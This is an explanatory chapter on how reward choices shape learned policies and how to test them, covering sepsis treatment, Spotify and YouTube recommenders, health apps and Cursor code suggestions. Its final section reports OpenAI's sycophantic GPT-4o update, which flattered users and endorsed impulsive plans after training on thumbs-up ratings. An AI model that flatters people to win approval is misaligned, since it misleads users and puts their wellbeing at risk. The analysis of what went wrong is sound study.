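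Kalimouttou and colleagues used a reward that was a weighted sum of hospital survival and changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The learned policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of the external patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with the doctors' 0.37. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the researchers found that the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the policy (95% interval 9% to 27%).

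The reward may partly explain why the learned policy favours vasopressin. The drug raises blood pressure and lets doctors give less norepinephrine, so it improves at least two of the five parts of the reward whether or not it saves lives. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, two randomised trials confirmed that vasopressin reduces norepinephrine use but found no overall reduction in deaths. In one trial, the death rate among less severely ill patients was lower with vasopressin, which gives some support to starting it early.

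The result also depended on how the team set up the problem. With γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99, the reduction in the odds of death was 9% and no longer statistically significant. A reward 119 hourly steps away keeps 30% of its weight at γ = 0.99 but only 0.2% at γ = 0.95, so the lower setting almost removes late deaths from the objective. The results were also not significant with two-hour steps or when all parts of the reward had equal weight.

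Confounding remains a possible explanation for the association. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor would have to raise both the likelihood of following the policy and the risk of death by more than 45% to explain all of it. Their two checks for spurious associations found none. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that survival depends mainly on how ill patients are when they start vasopressin, not on the exact timing. *ABC's of AI* also urges caution, because pooled randomised trials found only a 5% reduction in the risk of death, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase.

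### Comparing rewards without treating anyone

To learn whether adding the SOFA score to a survival reward leads to better treatment, a hospital has to estimate survival under the policies learned with and without the score. Their average returns cannot be compared because the two rewards use different scales. Distinguishing a death rate of 15% from one of 17% takes about 5,300 patients per policy at the significance level and power used for the trading policies. An effective sample of 94 gives each estimate a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, and unrecorded differences between patients add an error of unknown size.

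Records are more useful for finding faults in a reward. Designers can add up each term over real patients, as in the SOFA calculation, and check whether any term could outweigh survival. They can also retrain with other weights, as Kalimouttou and colleagues did, to see whether the recommendations or estimated benefits change. A change would show that the choice of reward matters, but not which version is right. An effective sample of a few dozen patients is a reason not to trust a favourable estimate.

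Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their policy on new patients, and they call for randomised trials before doctors use it. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, still describes the best time to start vasopressin as uncertain.

A randomised trial called VASSPR tests when to start vasopressin for septic shock, without using a learned policy. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, hospitals are randomly assigned to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. This keeps the severity of illness from determining which strategy a hospital uses, though doctors may depart from the assigned strategy for individual patients. The trial can test whether starting earlier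 saves lives, but comparing rewards would require randomising patients between policies trained on each one.

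## Field trials on platforms and in health apps

A field trial avoids the two main weaknesses of hospital records. The designers assign users to policies at random, so the groups differ only by chance, and nobody has to guess what would have happened under the new policy. If two groups get policies trained on different rewards, comparing their results on the true objective shows which reward was better for those users.

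The noisier the outcome, the more users the trial needs. If weekly listening on a streaming service has a standard deviation of three times its mean, the formula used for the trading policies gives about 490,000 users per group to detect a 1.7% difference in average listening, and about 140 million to detect a 0.1% difference. A large platform can easily run the first trial and might manage the second, but a hospital has too few patients for either.

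### Rewarding later listening instead of clicks

Spotify used to recommend the podcast that a user was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues changed the score to

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with a listen)

The 1 is for the day of the first listen, and the later days run to the end of a 60-day window. The second factor comes from a model of how often people with similar tastes returned to the show after discovering it anywhere in the app.

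The first trial ran for a week in 12 countries. Each user received one recommendation, chosen from a shortlist of 3 to 74 shows, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. All the policies picked the same show for 37% of users, so the comparison covers the other 63%. Among them, the long-term score led to 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show than the old score, and 32% more days of listening, although fewer people tried the show. The median was also more than 80% higher, so a few devoted listeners do not explain the gain.

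A second trial lasted nine weeks and reordered a whole row of recommendations on the home screen. By the eighth week, users in the long-term group listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes across the app. This figure is much smaller than 81% because it includes podcasts people would have played anyway. Total listening is also closer to what Spotify wants to increase, since extra listening to a recommended show could replace listening to another. The effect took weeks to build, so a one-week trial would have underestimated it.

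One recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of app use, so total listening would have been a noisy reward for Spotify to train on directly. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring that effect to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Counting only later listening to the recommended show removes most of the noise, and in an offline illustration it reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. This assumes that recommending one show does not affect listening to others. The increase in total listening is some evidence that the new listening did not just replace the old.

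People rarely find a particular new show by themselves, so Spotify can credit most first listens to the recommendation. When it selected promotions for some users but didn't display them, those users were about a tenth as likely to try the selected show as users who saw the promotion.

### Updating the 60-day forecast every day

The long-term score has a weakness with new releases. Its model learns only from people who discovered a show at least 60 days ago, so it has to give every newer show the same default value. *Impatient Bandits*, introduced in the first section, fills this gap with a forecast that improves as each day's listening arrives. Zhang and colleagues call such early data progressive feedback. The forecast works as follows:

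1. From older shows, estimate the usual pattern of listening over 60 days, how much shows differ from it, and how much listeners to the same show differ from each other.
2. Use this pattern as the initial belief about a new show.
3. Each day, compare the new listening data with the forecast. If people listen more than expected, raise the forecast for later days too, by an amount that depends on how closely early and late listening went together in older shows.
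4. Reduce the uncertainty in the belief to reflect the new data.

The calculation, a Bayesian filter, treats all these quantities as normally distributed. A single listener's record of ones and zeros is far from normal, but McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) pointed out in the first version of the paper that the average of many such records is close to normal.

### A history show and a quiz show

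Suppose Spotify releases a history show and a quiz show on the same day. Among older shows, people who tried a show listened on an average of 2 of the first 10 days and 4 of the first 60. Across shows, these averages had standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 days and a correlation of 0.9, so their covariance was 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9. Among listeners to the same show, the number of days they listened in the first 10 had a standard deviation of 2.

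After ten days, each show has 100 listeners. The new forecast for a show is

4 + [0.9 / (0.5² + 2²/100)] · (its ten-day average − 2)

The factor in square brackets is about 3.1, so each extra day of early listening raises the 60-day forecast by about 3.1 days. With fewer listeners, the factor would be smaller, because a high average would more often be due to luck.

| | History show | Quiz show |
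|---|---|---|
| Average days in the first ten | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Forecast for 60 days | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Chance of a first listen | 10% | 12% |
| Score with the default of 4 days | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Score with the forecast | 0.56 | 0.44 |

With the default value, Spotify would rank the quiz show first for its first two months, but the forecast lets Spotify switch to the history show after ten days.

The standard deviation of each forecast falls from 2 days to about 1.1. Adding more listeners helps only a little. Even with a million, ten days of data would leave a standard deviation of 0.87 days, because early and late listening are imperfectly correlated. Only more days of data would remove the remaining uncertainty.

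### Thompson sampling and the value of early data

A service that always recommends the show with the best forecast may never correct a mistake. If the first 100 people to try the quiz show were unusually hard to please, the service would stop recommending it and collect no more data on it. Thompson sampling avoids this. For each user, the algorithm draws a random value from its probability distribution for each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. Using only the forecasts for 60 days in the example, it would recommend the history show about 88% of the time and the quiz show about 12%. As more data arrive, the distributions narrow and the weaker show's share shrinks.

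Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average loss per user on any given day. Apart from a small rounding term, it is

exp(−V) · σ · √[2A · ln A / (σ²/τ² + n)]

Here A is the number of shows, σ is the standard deviation of 60-day listening among listeners to one show, τ is the standard deviation between shows, and n is the number of users whose 60 days are complete. Everything after exp(−V) is the bound for an algorithm that does not use early data. V is the value of progressive feedback, the information in incomplete records about a show's true average. Under the normal model, exp(−V) equals the uncertainty with the early data divided by the uncertainty without it. In the example, this ratio is 1.1/2, so early data would cut the bound by 45% before any 60-day result exists.

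The definition of V assumes early data from recommending the show to every user. Thompson sampling collects much less data on shows that look weak, and most of the proof deals with this difference. The proof works because shows the algorithm rarely picks are unlikely to be the best.

The reduction is more informative than the bound itself. With 200 shows and τ = 2, the bound without early data starts at a loss of 92 days of listening per user, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 60 days.

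In simulations based on records of 200 podcasts, the algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical one that received all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm trained on whether people came back the next day kept losing listening at a steady rate, so this proxy did not lead it to the best shows. The method's success depends on new shows behaving roughly like old ones. When the researchers replaced the initial belief learned from older shows with an uninformative one, the method did no better than waiting 60 days.

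### The live test of the daily forecasts

Zhang and colleagues then ran a two-month trial with hundreds of millions of users. It changed the order of podcasts in a row of up to 20 shows that the user had never played. The ranking used the long-term score from the earlier trials, with the default value for new shows in the control group and the daily forecasts in the treatment group. The trial did not use Thompson sampling or any other deliberate exploration, because exploration was not a priority for the Spotify teams involved. It therefore tested the forecasts but not the full algorithm or the theorem.

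The table shows how the treatment group differed from the control group, per recommendation that appeared on a user's screen.

| Measure | New shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days with a listen over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

In the treatment group, first listens to new shows rose by about 30% and listening days by over 50%, so listening days per first listen rose by at least 15%. New shows appeared on screen only about 2% more often, so most of the gain came from choosing different shows or showing them to different people. Six months later, the team could measure each show's listener retention and found that the forecasts had moved recommendations away from the half of new shows with the worst retention and towards those with the best.

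These measures count only listening that began with a tap on that row. Unlike the earlier nine-week trial, they do not show whether people listened to more podcasts overall. After further tests, Spotify adopted the method for podcast recommendations across the app.

### A YouTube page and the rest of the platform

YouTube suggests videos on its watch page, but people also reach videos through the home page and search. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that ranks suggestions by their effect on satisfaction across the whole platform. The score of a video is

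[chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving)] × lift

Both chances refer to the moment the user looks at that video. The lift is the future satisfaction expected if the user clicks it, minus the future satisfaction expected if they leave the list without clicking. Leaving has a positive value because the user may soon come back through another page.

Suppose leaving is worth 5. One video has a click fraction of 0.5 and a future value of 8, and another has a click fraction of 0.4 and a future value of 9.5. The scores are 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 1.5 and 0.4 × (9.5 − 5) = 1.8, so the second video ranks higher. If the system treats leaving as worth 0, the scores are 4 and 3.8, and the order reverses.

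The live results use YouTube's own measure of long-term satisfaction.

| Change | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the old hand-built formula with a simple version of the system | +0.21% | 0.04% to 0.38% |
| Add the chance of leaving | +0.66% | 0.60% to 0.72% |
| Treat leaving as worthless | −0.46% | −0.49% to −0.43% |

Assigning no value to leaving the watch page raised satisfaction from that page's suggestions by 0.2% but lowered total satisfaction. A team that measured only its own page would have launched the worse version.

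The system also has to keep several secondary measures above set levels. One change to the model's architecture shifted a secondary measure by 13.15% with fixed weights, but by only 1.46% when the system adjusted the weights automatically. This is a practical reason to use limits rather than fixed weights, in addition to the arguments in the section on proxies.

### What company trials leave out

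Wu and colleagues ran each test for about a week, which is too short to observe users' behaviour months later. A gain might fade once the suggestions stop feeling new, or it might grow, as it did at Spotify.

Companies also choose the measures. Spotify measures days and minutes of listening in its trials, so it cannot tell enjoyment from habit without asking listeners whether they were glad they spent the time.

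Most published trials describe systems that a company later launched. If a company tests 20 reward changes that have no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement, and that one is the most likely to be published. This is a greater concern for the first YouTube result than for the others because its interval almost reaches zero.

A randomized trial can also miss changes in how creators behave. If most listeners still get the old recommendations, podcasters have little reason to adapt their shows to the new ones. After a full launch, they might split one long episode into several short ones to raise the number of listening days.

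### A greedy recommender on public data

Researchers outside these companies usually test recommendation methods on public records of film ratings. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) compared several reinforcement learning methods with a greedy one, which always recommends the film with the highest predicted rating at that moment. The records don't show how users would have rated other films, so the researchers trained a network to simulate the users and made 40 recommendations to each simulated user. The table gives the average simulated rating.

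| Dataset | Greedy | Best long-term method |
|---|---|---|
| EachMovie | 5.116 | 5.079 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 4.680 | 4.689 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 4.536 | 4.483 |
| Netflix | 4.689 | 4.655 |

The long-term methods got gradually worse as the researchers raised the discount factor, which fits the earlier analysis of later rewards that do not depend on the action. The team also searched for the best sequence of films by keeping the ten most promising sequences at each step. On every dataset, the greedy choice scored at least 98.4% as high as the best sequence this search found. However, the search drops sequences that start badly, so it could miss a film that users rate poorly but that leads them to enjoy others later.

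Lee and colleagues conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing long-term methods because they contain immediate ratings but no delayed outcomes, such as whether people kept using the service. This finding is compatible with Spotify's results. Spotify's recommender also picks the highest-scoring shows each time without planning a sequence, and its gains came from including a later outcome in the score. The evidence is therefore stronger for measuring outcomes over a longer period than for planning many recommendations ahead.

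### When to send a toothbrushing prompt

Health apps have far fewer users to learn from. Oralytics is an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes its first trial, planned for about 72 people over 70 days. Before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, the algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. That gives 140 decisions per person and about 10,000 in total.

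The true objective is the sum of brushing quality over the trial, where the quality of one session is

the smaller of 180 and (seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard)

A prompt may improve tonight's brushing, but too many prompts can annoy people or teach them to ignore the app. A full reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle learn this delayed effect. The researchers expected too little data for that, especially as people in an earlier study had skipped 48% of their brushing sessions. They chose a bandit algorithm, which considers only the next session, and put the delayed effect into the reward:

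training reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt

The cost is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, the cost is the sum of

- ξ₁, if the person's recent brushing quality is above 111 and they recently received prompts more than half of the time,
- ξ₂, if they recently received prompts more than 80% of the time.

"Recently" means the past week, with the latest sessions counting most. The first threshold is lower because the researchers believe people who already brush well get annoyed sooner.

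Suppose ξ₁ is 30 and a prompt would add 20 seconds to tonight's brushing. For someone who brushes well and has recently received prompts 60% of the time, sending another changes the reward by 20 − 30 = −10, so the algorithm should skip it. After two or three skipped prompts, that share falls below half and the penalty no longer applies.

The cost term roughly approximates how much a prompt reduces future value. Unlike potential-based shaping, it can change which policy earns the most reward. It is meant to do so here, because an algorithm that optimizes only one session ahead would otherwise send too many prompts. Trella and colleagues still judge the algorithm by brushing quality alone.

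The researchers chose the weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ by running the algorithm on simulated users and comparing the resulting brushing quality for both the average user and the worst-off users, because an average alone could hide a group of people who stop responding. A serious limitation is that the simulation used recorded brushing from people who had never received prompts, so the researchers had to assume how quickly users would tire of them.

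The team ran the first trial from autumn 2023 to summer 2024 with about 80 participants. Everyone got the same learning algorithm, which randomly decided whether to send each prompt, using probabilities it had learned. Such a trial can estimate how a prompt affects the next brushing session, but not whether subtracting the penalty from the reward improved brushing, because no group received an algorithm trained without the penalty.

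### Walking suggestions and predicted rewards

A trial of the HeartSteps app provides field evidence that people do tire of prompts. In the six-week trial, which Klasnja and colleagues published in 2019, the app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to suggest activity to each of 44 adults. At the start, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by 66%. Averaged over the whole trial, the increase was only 14%. A designer who had ended the trial after the first few days would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

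A later HeartSteps algorithm included a term for delayed effects. According to Trella and colleagues, this term depended only on how many suggestions a person had received, while the penalty in Oralytics also depends on how well the person has been doing.

Half-hour step counts are a noisy reward, because a bus ride or a meeting can affect them more than any suggestion from the app. Gao and colleagues, whose work on survey burden is covered in the section on proxies, describe a way to train on a predicted reward instead. In their physical-activity app, the reward can depend on how committed the user currently is to being active, which the app learns for certain only by asking. When it doesn't ask, the algorithm estimates the probability of each level of commitment from the user's other data and averages the reward over them. For example, suppose the reward is 8 if the user is committed and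 3 if they are not. If the algorithm estimates a 60% chance that the user is committed, it trains on 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

As with the surrogate index, the prediction varies less than the outcome, but mistakes in the model of the user lead to systematic errors. Gao and colleagues also explain that the app cannot stop surveying users altogether, because the best action depends on a person's current level of commitment, which is hidden and keeps changing. If the reward were the only hidden quantity, the app could eventually learn the average reward of each action and stop the surveys.

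### Training on users' reactions

Some companies train language models directly on the reactions of live users, which arrive within seconds. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described such a system in September 2025. Its model suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

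0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. Acceptance is still a proxy for useful code, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and find a bug in it a week later.

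OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows how training on reactions can go wrong. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

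The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI noted. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

As in the courier example, changing the relative weight of two rewards can suddenly change which behaviour training favours. If flattering answers get more thumbs-up ratings than honest ones, training starts to favour flattery once the weight on those ratings is large enough.

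Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI went ahead with the release, giving more weight to the positive results than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

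Random assignment could not have prevented this mistake, because the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether users liked the answers at the time. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy separately by asking the model the same question several times, with the user claiming a different opinion each time, and counting how often the answer changed to match. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good.
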